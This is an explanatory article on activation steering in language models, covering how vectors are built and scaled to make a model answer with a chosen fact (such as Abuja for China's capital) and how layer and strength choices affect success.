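# Activation steering toward chosen facts, and how its success is measured

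## What it means to steer a model toward a chosen fact

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a language model's output by altering its internal state while it runs. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Early work mostly steered broad qualities of text, such as sentiment, toxicity or topic. Steering toward a chosen fact has a narrower aim, which is to make the model answer with a fact the experimenter picked in advance, even though the prompt asks for a different one.

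Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Given a prompt about the capital of China, the unmodified model gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, many of which people can interpret. They found one group of features tied to China and another tied to Nigeria. When they set the China features to zero and raised the Nigeria features above their natural level, the model answered "Abuja", Nigeria's capital, even though the prompt still asked about China. In another test, they left the China features unchanged, suppressed the features for "capital city" and raised those for "language", and the model answered "Chinese".

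### How a model arrives at "Beijing"

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called a vector. In GPT-2-XL, a model common in early steering work, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and a feedforward network, which processes each position separately.

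The attention and MLP parts of a transformer layer each read a token's vector, compute something from it and add the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering depends on this, because later layers read a vector added by an experimenter the same way they read another layer's output.

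After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a prediction. Its output matrix, also known as the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the row u for token t by the final state h gives that token's score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

logit(t) = u(t) · h

p(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ exp(logit(k)), summed over every token k

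The model emits a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again for the next one.

### The steering equation

The basic operation is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, computed from the prompt. The steering vector v has the same length as h, and its direction represents the intended change, such as from China toward Nigeria. The steering strength α scales v: zero leaves h unchanged, a larger positive value changes it more, and a negative value changes it in the opposite direction. The new state h′ replaces h, and the model continues its computation as usual.

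The equation does not specify the layer or the token positions, and researchers' choices vary considerably. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, always add the vector at one layer and at the final token of the prompt, where the prediction forms. With a vector for the country-to-capital task, the prompt "England:" should continue with "London". Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, also use one layer but can add their vector at other positions in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, add theirs at the final token about a third of the way through the layers (layer 9 of 28 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). For longer outputs, they also add it at each new token.

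The Abuja case also amounts to adding a vector to the state. A sparse autoencoder represents the state as a weighted sum of feature directions, so changing one feature's weight from f to f′ adds (f′ − f) times that feature's direction. The sum of these changes over all the China and Nigeria features at a layer corresponds to αv. Deng and colleagues repeat the operation at every layer where the chosen features occur. They also pass on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original state, which removes whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

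The effect of adding v depends on the layer where it is added. Ignoring a rescaling step, adding v after the last layer changes the logit of token t by α(u(t) · v), which is the same for every prompt. The vector can promote "Abuja" or demote "Beijing", but it does so regardless of the question. If v is added earlier, the remaining layers compute with it, so its effect can depend on the rest of the prompt. Todd and colleagues found that their vectors lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which they read as evidence that the vectors trigger later computation rather than simply encode an answer.

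### Four aims that share a name

Papers on factual steering have at least four different goals, and an output that counts as success for one may be a failure for another. The goals are easier to distinguish if we separate the concept a prompt is about (China) from the relation, which is the property requested (its capital). The table gives the correct result for each goal, along with a second question that would expose a mix-up between goals.

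| Aim | Correct answer to "What is the capital of China?" | Second question, same intervention | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the concept, China to Nigeria | Abuja | What is the currency of China? | Naira |
| Change the relation, capital to currency | Yuan or renminbi | What is the capital of Japan? | Yen |
| Push one fixed answer, "Paris" | Paris | What is the capital of Japan? | Paris |
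| Change the language of the reply to French | Pékin | What is the capital of Egypt? | Le Caire |

Steering that changes the concept, such as the country, should change the answer for whatever relation the prompt names. When Deng and colleagues turned the China features off and the Nigeria features up in Gemma, the model answered a question about China's language with "English" at 71% probability, followed by Yoruba, another language of Nigeria. Steering that changes the relation has to keep the country and change what is asked about it. The target can then have more than one name, and a scorer who accepts only one will undercount successes. When the same researchers steered a question about China's language toward currency, the top tokens were "Yuan" at 12% and "Ren", the start of "renminbi", at 8.4%.

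Making a model give a fixed answer is a more modest goal. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues take the prompt "Rome is in" and ask whether multiplying a few activation vectors by scalars can flip the prediction from "France" to "Italy". They want the method to work in both directions, leave other tokens unaffected and change as few activations as possible. These criteria don't require the model to treat Rome as a different city or to answer any other question differently.

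An edit that only pushes the model toward a fixed answer can look like a change of concept if the experimenter tests just one question. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023) controlled for this in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They edited the state at a subject's name so that a prompt about Miles Davis's instrument would yield "guitar", the answer for Cat Stevens, instead of "trumpet". For comparison, they wrote the answer itself into the same position, once using the output matrix's row for "guitar" and once using the final state from a run on Cat Stevens. Their edit behaved differently from both. It had nearly the same effect as replacing the entire state for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens, as one would expect if the edit had changed the subject and not just inserted a word.

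Changing the language of the reply changes only how the fact is worded. This is easy to confuse with changing the relation "language of a country", whose answer for China is "Chinese" whatever language the model replies in. Translation tasks are a borderline case. Todd and colleagues made a vector for translating single English words into French, and after supplying the word it sometimes translated the whole sentence, so a vector built for a relation also changed the language of the reply.

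### Steering compared with prompting, fine-tuning and weight editing

Steering a model toward a fact is useful mostly as evidence about how the model works. If adding a particular vector at a particular place changes the answer as a researcher predicted, that place probably carries information the model uses to answer. For simply getting the word "Abuja", typing "Nigeria" into the prompt is easier and more reliable than using a steering vector. Steering does have some practical advantages over prompting, because its strength can be varied continuously and it takes up no room in the model's input. However, the user must choose a layer and a strength, and needs access to the model's internal states, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't offer. This is one reason most experiments on facts use open models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest systems.

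Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights and so affects every later run. It takes far more resources than steering but is more flexible. The version of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* prepared for the 2025 ICLR conference compares the two methods, and the researchers doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill. Presumably it can't teach a new fact either, and the Nigeria features could produce "Abuja" only because Gemma's weights already linked the two.

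Weight editing is the method most similar to steering in what it achieves, but its effects last. An editor changes selected weights to alter one stored association, so that the model gives, for instance, Abuja as China's capital in every later conversation. Earlier research that Hernandez and colleagues review places most factual information in the weights of the feedforward layers. When the model reads a name, these layers add facts about it to the state at that name, and later layers select the fact that the prompt calls for. Steering changes the state but not the weights, so once the experimenter removes the vector, the model answers "Beijing" again on the next run.

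Even without steering, a model can therefore give a wrong answer while the right one can still be read from its internal state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then left the sentence for the model to finish. GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied a linear readout for the relevant relation to the model's internal state at the last mention of the subject (England), the true answer came first in 54% of cases.

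### Origins

Researchers had known since the 2010s that simple arithmetic on word vectors could solve analogies, and by 2022 others had found vectors that steered a language model's output, but each vector had to be optimised separately. In 2023 Turner and colleagues made steering vectors without optimisation. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other and added the difference to a new run. In GPT-2-XL a vector for weddings raised the share of completions with wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. They first claimed the best results yet on reducing toxicity and on one kind of sentiment control, but withdrew that claim in the ICLR version because stronger methods had appeared. Later in 2023 Todd and colleagues used vectors to steer models toward tasks rather than qualities of text.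 They built these "function vectors" from prompts with worked examples (France, Paris; Spain, Madrid) and added them to prompts with none. Over six tasks, one of them naming a country's capital, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the much larger Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model gets right when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Supplying a relation to a prompt that has none is also easier than overriding an existing one, which the relation change in the Abuja experiments requires. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) extended the procedure to three Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters.

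Two other papers from 2023 helped to explain why addition should work on facts at all. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, followed GPT-2 Medium as it answered a question about Poland's capital, applying the output matrix after each layer to see which token led. "Poland" led at layer 18; then the feedforward network of layer 19 added its output, and "Warsaw" took over. The researchers put that same output vector into runs on a repeating pattern of three unrelated words and a country's name, which broke off just where the name was due again. Where the pattern called for "China", the vector brought up "Beijing". Across countries the right capital reached first place in only 21.3% of cases, and in about 37% the vector had no real effect, so the mechanism was far from complete. Hernandez and colleagues approached the question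 from the subject's side. They approximated the model's path from the state s at a subject's name to the final state o, from which it reads the answer, by a linear map:

o ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the offset b belong to one relation and come from eight examples. If the map holds, adding the difference between the Nigeria and China states to s shifts o by W times that difference, which is just the step from "Beijing" to "Abuja". For 48% of the 47 relations they tested, the map reproduced the model's own answer for most subjects. For others it failed badly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The worst cases tended to be relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and the researchers suggest that such sets may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. Which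 relations allow a linear readout is still a research question, and *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) is a recent paper on it.

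## Building the vector and setting its strength

To steer a model with h′ = h + αv, researchers must choose a vector v and a strength α. They get vectors for facts in four main ways. They subtract one average of the model's states from another, add up the outputs of certain attention heads when a prompt contains worked examples, take a direction from a sparse autoencoder, or train the vector on the target answer.

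### Difference of means

Suppose the target is "Paris". The experimenter collects some prompts that "Paris" would correctly complete and some that need another answer, runs the model on all of them, and records the residual stream at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average of h over "Paris" prompts) − (average of h over other prompts)

Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever both sets share, such as the grammar of a sentence about a city. Accidental differences between the sets stay in v along with the intended one, so the prompts should match as closely as possible apart from the answer. The method needs no training and only a few dozen prompts.

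*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used 20 prompts with the answer "Paris" and 20 with the answer "London" to steer Gemma 2 2B and OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With a strength of 1 and a suitable layer, Gemma continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", and OLMo placed the British government in Paris. Every test prompt had "London" as its normal answer, so this shows only steering toward a fixed answer.

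A vector of this kind works only if it favours the right word at the output. Billa applied the output matrix to each steering vector and found that the target's resulting score correlated with the gain in the target's probability, at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models. Steering with a vector meant to separate odd from even numbers barely changed the answer. The word "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens that vector promoted, because the two averages used to build it differed in a direction that had little to do with the word.

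### A worked example

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, and all values are invented. The example adds the vector after the last layer and ignores the rescaling step before the output matrix, so a token's logit is u · h.

Two "Paris" prompts give the states (0, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 4), with the average (1, 2, 3). Two "London" prompts give (3, 0, 3) and (3, 0, 1), with the average (3, 0, 2). The steering vector is therefore

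v = (1, 2, 3) − (3, 0, 2) = (−2, 2, 1)

The vocabulary has three tokens. Their rows in the output matrix are (1, 0, 0) for "London", (0, 1, 0) for "Paris" and (−1, 0, 1) for "French". A new prompt about Big Ben produces the state h = (3, 1, 1), and the experimenter tries strengths of 1 and 5.

| Strength | State after steering | "London": logit, probability | "Paris": logit, probability | "French": logit, probability |
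|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 1) | 3, 87.6% | 1, 11.8% | −2, 0.6% |
| 1 | (1, 3, 2) | 1, 10.7% | 3, 78.7% | 1, 10.7% |
| 5 | (−7, 11, 6) | −7, under 0.1% | 11, 11.9% | 13, 88.1% |

Each unit of strength lowers the logit of "London" by 2 and raises that of "Paris" by 2, so the two tie at a strength of 0.5 and "Paris" leads clearly at 1. At a strength of 5, the probability of "Paris" has fallen almost to its starting value, because the logit of "French" rises by 3 per unit and has overtaken that of "Paris".

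The extra gain for "French" comes from the third coordinate, where the "Paris" prompts happened to average 1 higher than the "London" prompts, perhaps because they contained more text about France. With better-matched prompts, the vector would have been (−2, 2, 0). "Paris" and "French" would then have risen at the same rate, and the probability of "Paris" would have levelled off at about 95% as the strength increased.

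### Function vectors

The same subtraction can isolate a relation instead of an answer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took the state at the last token of 15 prompts that contained worked examples of a task and subtracted the average for 15 prompts that contained none:

v = (average of h with examples) − (average of h without examples)

The study covered 12 tasks, one of them naming the capitals of 90 countries, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

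Todd and colleagues build their function vectors from a small set of attention heads. They first average each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Madrid and Spain with Rome, and the model can no longer tell what the task is. Into this spoiled run they insert one head's average from the correct prompts, and measure how much the right answer recovers:

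effect of a head = p(right answer, with the head's average inserted) − p(right answer, without it)

They average each head's effect over prompts and tasks, then keep the strongest heads, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. Selecting the heads takes far more computation than a subtraction, but the resulting vectors work much better than the model's whole average state. In the six-task test, they raised GPT-J's accuracy to 57.5%, while adding the whole average state at the same layer reached only 9.5%.

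Because the vector carries the relation, the prompt can still supply the country. Adding the country-capital vector shifted the model's continuation of a sentence about the Netherlands toward Amsterdam, although nothing in the sentence called for a capital. When Todd and colleagues applied the output matrix directly to this vector, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, which looks like a general push toward capital cities. That push accounts for only part of the effect. A substitute vector built to promote the same top 100 tokens scored 58.1% on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original. On antonyms, the substitute scored 4.8% and the original 48.2%. Nadaf also found function vectors with accuracy above 90% whose top tokens made no sense.

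This seems to conflict with Billa's finding that a vector must point at the target word. The results probably differ because Billa's vector has to produce one particular answer, while a function vector triggers later computation.

Function vectors can also be combined. In one task, GPT-J had to name the capital of the last country in a list, such as Paris for a list ending in France. Todd and colleagues added the vector for "repeat the last item" to the vector for "capital of the first item" and subtracted the vector for "repeat the first item". GPT-J was correct 60% of the time with the combined vector, compared with 15% with a vector extracted for the full task and 32% with ten worked examples in the prompt. Combining vectors doesn't always work better. When the task was to translate the last item into French, accuracy was 6% with the combined vector and 16% with the extracted one.

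A close relative, the task vector, replaces the state instead of adding to it. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, put both in one formula, which in this notation is

h′ = βh + αv

with β = 1 for function vectors, β = 0 for task vectors, and α usually 1 for both. Replacement discards everything the last token's state held about the current prompt, so the model has to recover the country from earlier positions. Da Silva and colleagues tried these methods on models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and many of the models showed no improvement.

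### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder supplies ready-made directions. In the form that *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses, it reconstructs a state as a constant b plus a sum of decoder vectors d, each multiplied by the activation z of its feature. Some part of the state, e, always escapes the reconstruction, so the exact state is

h = b + Σ z(k)d(k) + e, summed over every feature k

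If only feature j changes, from z(j) to a new activation c, everything else cancels, which gives the rule behind the Abuja case:

h′ − h = c·d(j) − z(j)d(j) = (c − z(j))·d(j)

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, steers this way and keeps e, whereas Deng and colleagues drop it.

Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value, so the amount it adds depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose an experimenter clamps a Nigeria feature at 40. On a prompt about China, where the feature is at 0, this adds 40 times the feature's decoder vector. On a prompt that already mentions Nigeria, where the feature is at 25, it adds only 15 times the vector. Adding a constant 40 times the vector would raise the feature to 65 on the second prompt.

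Once someone has trained an autoencoder for the model being steered, the experimenter needs no prompts to build the vector, only a way to find the right feature. Public collections include autoencoders for Gemma and Llama models, but researchers who wanted one for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct in 2026 found nothing suitable.

Decoder vectors also overlap. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), adding α times one unit-length direction also moves another by about αc, where c is their cosine similarity. For example, if the directions for Nigeria and Ghana had a similarity of 0.6, raising the first by 40 would raise the second by about 24, which would boost "Accra" as well as "Abuja".

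Researchers disagree about how well sparse autoencoder features steer compared with simpler vectors. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive, performing worse than both difference of means and prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that they can beat simple baselines. AxBench scores how well a model works a concept into a longer reply. Replacing one fact with another is a different task, so the ranking may not apply to it.

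### Vectors trained on the answer

The most direct method is to search for the vector that makes the target answer likely. Wu and colleagues include a version, the supervised steering vector, which solves

choose v to maximise Σ log p(y(t) | prompt, earlier words of y, state h + v)

where y is the desired response and t runs over its tokens. For a one-token answer, the sum is just the log probability of "Paris". Gradient descent computes how the probability would respond to a small change in each entry of v, adjusts the entries accordingly and repeats.

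In the worked example, the first adjustment is proportional to the output row for "Paris" minus the average of all three rows, weighted by their current probabilities. The result, about (−0.87, 0.88, −0.01), points away from "London" and toward "Paris", as the difference of means does. It has almost none of that vector's stray third coordinate, because changing that coordinate barely affects the objective.

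Training thus avoids picking up some incidental features of the data, but it can find a direction that produces the answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the fact. A high success rate is therefore weaker evidence about the model when the vector was trained than when it was averaged. Training also takes more resources than averaging, though it can work with modest amounts of data. AxBench supplies 144 training examples per concept, half of which show the concept. Wu and colleagues introduced a variant that trains one vector to both detect and produce a concept, and it was the only steering method in their comparison that was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning.

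### Removing what all states share

An average of activations can be a poor steering vector unless something is subtracted from it. The states of a language model don't scatter evenly around zero but sit off to one side, in roughly the same direction for every text. Jorgensen and colleagues describe the state for text i as

x(i) = a(i)f + b + n(i)

where f is the direction for the wanted behaviour, a(i) is its amount in that text, b is the shared offset and n(i) is everything peculiar to the text. Over many texts the n(i) average out, which leaves a multiple of f plus b. The average over a sample of ordinary training text is approximately b, and subtracting it leaves f. This is mean-centring.

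The offset can be large enough to hide a vector's content. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's states over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then applied the output matrix to each average to see which words it favoured. All three favoured the same words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After mean-centring, the fantasy vector favoured "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports vector favoured "victorious".

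Mean-centring function vectors made from whole-state averages in GPT-J raised accuracy at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7% over six tasks, with large gains on capitals and on translation into French. It didn't help at some other layers, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would.

A difference of means already includes this correction, because b appears in both averages and cancels out. Its success rate can be much higher than a plain average's. In a study mainly about source prompts, the success rate on Gemma 2 9B was 0.206 with a plain average and 0.767 with a difference of means. Both methods used the same source prompts and read the same position.

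### Which text the activations come from

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) kept the method of adding the vector fixed and varied only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. It compared three sources: a prompt asking for the target behaviour, the prompt together with a reply that showed the behaviour, and the reply alone. From each source, it took either the state at the last token or the average over all tokens.

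The experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The 20 targets were 11 everyday things for the model to mention (such as cats or coffee), seven styles or moods, refusal, and nonsensical answers. Each vector came from 16 source prompts. The researchers applied up to five ways of turning activations into a vector and tested the results on 1,950 combinations of target and question per model. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged whether each output showed the target and was still readable. The table gives the average success rate over the three models, with the best layers and strength for each condition.

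| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and reply | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Reply only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

A vector built from replies full of cat mentions is poor at making the model mention cats. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful state is the one just before the behaviour, when the model has processed the instruction and is about to follow it. For Qwen, however, averaging over the prompt and reply worked slightly better (0.527) than using the last token of the prompt (0.506). They attribute this to moments during the reply when the model is about to continue the behaviour, some of which the average captures.

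Selecting the best settings inflates the rates for every condition, but it doesn't explain why the last token of the prompt beats the average over the reply. When the researchers chose the layers and strength on one set of questions and tested on another, the last token still led by 0.20 to 0.29, depending on the model. The absolute rates are much less reliable because they depend on the judge. With Gemma 3 27B as the judge, Llama's rate rose from 0.336 to 0.797 for the last token of the prompt and from 0.119 to 0.589 for the average over the reply. The last token still had the higher rate, but 0.476 is not a reliable measure of how often steering works.

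None of these averages includes a factual task. The closest evidence on factual steering comes from a separate test with 16 relations and 958 input-output pairs. The researchers scored it by matching the text of the answer. The relations included a country's capital and currency code, a city's country, a celebrity's nationality and an athlete's sport, alongside translation and word-form tasks. States from just before the answer again steered far better than states from text that already contained it. Two features of the design limit what this result shows about facts. Sources without an answer used the last token, while those with an answer used an average, so they differed in position as well as text. The vector also only had to supply a relation for a bare input such as "China", with no competing question to override.

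For factual steering, the source prompt should stop right before the answer, and the vector should use the last token's state, as Nadaf's function vectors do. Ye and colleagues found a further improvement that they call tail subtraction. Each source prompt contains an instruction, some examples and a final question with the start of a reply. They also run the model on the final question and the start of the reply alone, and subtract the resulting state from the full prompt's state before averaging. The difference is the effect of the instruction and examples on an otherwise identical ending. On the behavioural targets, tail subtraction raised the success rate from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen, compared with subtracting ordinary negative prompts.

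### Where to add the vector, and in what units

For a one-word answer, adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt interferes least, because the model can still use the rest of the prompt unaltered. Adding it at every position also changes what the attention heads read from earlier tokens, including the name of the country. For longer answers, *CorrSteer* (2025) adds its vectors from the last prompt token through the reply, while *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds them to every token of the prompt and reply.

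A strength of 10 means little without the length of the vector and of the state. In the Steering grids experiments, states had an average length of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. The researchers scaled their vectors to length 1 and tried strengths up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively, so the largest additions were between roughly 30% and 65% of the state's length. Length varies within a model too. If a unit vector is perpendicular to the state, adding it at strength α gives a new length of

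√(‖h‖² + α²)

A strength of 1,000 should then have lengthened the Qwen states by about 18%. The measured increase was 57%, because states in the generated text were only about 840 long and the same addition was larger relative to them.

If a difference-of-means vector isn't rescaled, adding it at a strength of 1 moves one average exactly onto the other, as (3, 0, 2) + v = (1, 2, 3) does in the worked example. For a sparse autoencoder, the scale comes from the feature's own activations. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies the decoder vector by the feature's highest observed activation and then by the strength. CorrSteer uses the feature's average activation on examples that the model got right. *Scaling Monosemanticity* usually had to set a feature outside its natural range to get interesting effects, and typically used values between −10 and 10 times its maximum activation.

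### Why too much strength breaks the output

Part of the reason is already visible in the worked example. If m(t) = u(t) · v is the amount that one unit of strength adds to the logit of token t, the softmax formula gives

p(t) at strength α ∝ p(t) at strength 0 × exp(α m(t))

A token's probability rises only while its m(t) exceeds the average of m over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Increasing the strength shifts probability toward tokens with high m, which raises this average. The average eventually exceeds the m of every token except the one with the highest m, so the probabilities of all the others eventually fall. In the example, m is −2 for "London", 2 for "Paris" and 3 for "French", and the probability of "Paris" peaks at about 82% near a strength of 1.3.

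Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this rise and fall occurs in a simplified language model and observed it in eleven real ones. In their theory, tokens unrelated to the target peak at lower strengths than related tokens, which leaves a range of strengths where steering works and the output still has some variety. Far above that range, a handful of tokens dominate the output. With a vector for joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

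The rescaling step does further damage. Before the output matrix reads the state, the model divides it by a measure of its size. A very large αv dominates that measure, so the prompt's contribution shrinks toward zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when the vector is added at every position, the logits approach those of v alone as α grows, whatever the prompt. If the worked example included a simple version of this step (dividing by the root mean square of the three numbers), at extreme strengths "French" would settle at 62%, "Paris" at 35% and "London" at 3% for any question. The words the model has just written also stop mattering, so the same few tokens recur, which would explain why heavily steered models often repeat themselves. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamping a feature at 100 times its maximum typically caused this kind of repetition.

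When the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers must also process states unlike any in training. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that once a state drifts far enough from the natural range, general degradation outweighs the effect of the intended direction, and that this happened with every autoencoder it tested. Larger models also degrade. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added difference-of-means vectors at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5 27B. At a strength of 3, only 63 of 313 replies passed a coherence threshold, and at a strength of 5, only 4 did.

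The breakdown takes different forms, and a single measure can miss some of them. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that some models collapsed into repeating a word such as "contentment", while others produced incoherent text, which in Qwen2.5's case included stray Chinese tokens. A common check is perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Perplexity was high for the incoherent text but low for the repetitions, because a repeated word is easy to predict.

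Even weak steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that at small strengths, the added error grows with the square of α, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples it. They suggest first finding the highest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and hasn't collapsed onto a few tokens, then choosing the strength below it that best produces the target while keeping the added error under a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues guard against a lucky choice by selecting the strength on half of their test instructions and scoring it on the other half. Neither procedure finds a value that suits every question, because the peak depends on how probable each token was before steering. If the model gives "London" a probability of 99% on one prompt and 60% on another, the first needs a higher strength, which may take the second past its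 peak.

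## Choosing the layer and predicting which facts can be steered

Researchers often add a steering vector near the middle of the network out of habit. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) lists the middle third of the layers as a common rule of thumb, and Billa calls the middle layer the standard choice. This choice can fail completely for facts. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, Billa's vector for "Paris" redirected prompts about London when added at layer 22 but changed nothing at layer 13.

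The dependable alternative is to test every layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes a two-step search on a separate set of prompts. The researchers first add the vector at each layer with strengths of −1 and 1 and find the layer where the two results differ most. They then try nine strengths on each of the nine layers around it and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. For a 32-layer model, this takes well over a hundred settings for one vector. Testing only one fixed layer takes less compute, but according to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), it can make steering look unreliable even when it would work well at another layer.

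If a measurement could identify the layer without any steering, it would save this effort and might also show in advance which facts can't be steered. Two studies from April 2026 tried the logit lens for this. Billa found that it predicts where steering works, but Nadaf found vectors that steer well where it detects nothing.

### The logit lens as a predictor

The logit lens is the method that Merullo and colleagues used to watch "Poland" give way to "Warsaw", which applies the model's output layer to a state from partway through the network. Billa turns it into a score for each layer:

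A(layer) = share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest logit at that layer

Suppose a prompt about London has the state (1, 1, 3) at one layer and (3, 1, 1) at a later one. With the output matrix from the earlier worked example, the logits of "London", "Paris" and "French" are 1, 1 and 2 at the first layer, so the prompt counts as a miss there. At the later layer they are 3, 1 and −2, so it counts as a hit. A layer with hits on 5 of 20 prompts scores 0.25. Running the model once per prompt gives the states at every layer, and no training is needed. Billa estimates that searching all the layers of a 32-layer model by steering would take about 30 times as much computation.

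The main tests used five sets of prompts on Gemma 2 2B: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes, and analogies. Lens accuracy was zero for every set through layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families showed the same late rise. The geography set, which covered capitals, continents and languages, was the only one about facts about the world, and its peak accuracy in Gemma was the lowest, at 0.28.

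For each set, Billa chose one target answer, such as "Spanish" for geography, and built a difference-of-means vector for it at every layer. Adding the vector to prompts with other answers raised the target's probability most at the layers where lens accuracy was high. The rank correlation between lens accuracy and this increase across layers was between 0.72 and 0.87, where 1 would mean that both measures put the layers in the same order. Part of this correlation reflects depth, because both measures tend to rise toward the output. After a correction for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51. The remaining correlation was weakest for geography, where it could have been due to chance.

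The table shows how much steering raised the target's probability in Gemma for each way of choosing the layer. The classifier is a logistic regression trained to tell the target prompts from the others. A dash means there were too few target prompts to test the classifier.

| Prompts | Best layer found by full search | Layer with highest lens accuracy | Second-to-last layer | Layer where the classifier does best |
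|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The lens identified the best layer or one almost as good every time, but only because this comparison leaves out the final layer. When Billa compared the lens with a trained version and included the final layer, the lens's pick for geography was layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of its best effect. Always steering at the second-to-last layer also gave 79% to 100% of the best gain, so in this model most of the benefit comes from steering late, and the lens adds a modest improvement.

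The classifier did much worse, although it separated the two groups of prompts with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Each state contains 2,304 numbers, so the classifier can almost always find a direction that separates the groups, but that direction may not affect the answer.

The tuned lens, a trained version of the lens, first corrects each layer's state to look more like a final one. It revealed answers at earlier layers but was poor for choosing where to steer. Steering at the layers selected with it gave 8% of the best effect for analogies and 47% for sequences, although it did identify the best layer for geography. Billa attributes this to the steering vector getting no such correction, which makes the uncorrected lens closer to what happens to the vector in the model.

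### Why the vector has to point at the answer

The argument behind the lens starts from the effect of a vector v on the output. Let C stand for the final rescaling and the output matrix together. If C is approximately linear, then

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

Steering raises the target's probability if C(v) gives the target a higher score than competing tokens. High lens accuracy means the output layer can already separate "Paris" states from "London" states, so the difference between their averages should favour "Paris" over "London". If accuracy is low, the two groups may differ in ways the output layer can't yet use.

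The approximation ignores every layer between the steered one and the output. This is reasonable near the end of the network, where little computation remains, but much less so in the middle. The argument is therefore better at explaining why late steering works than at proving that early steering must fail.

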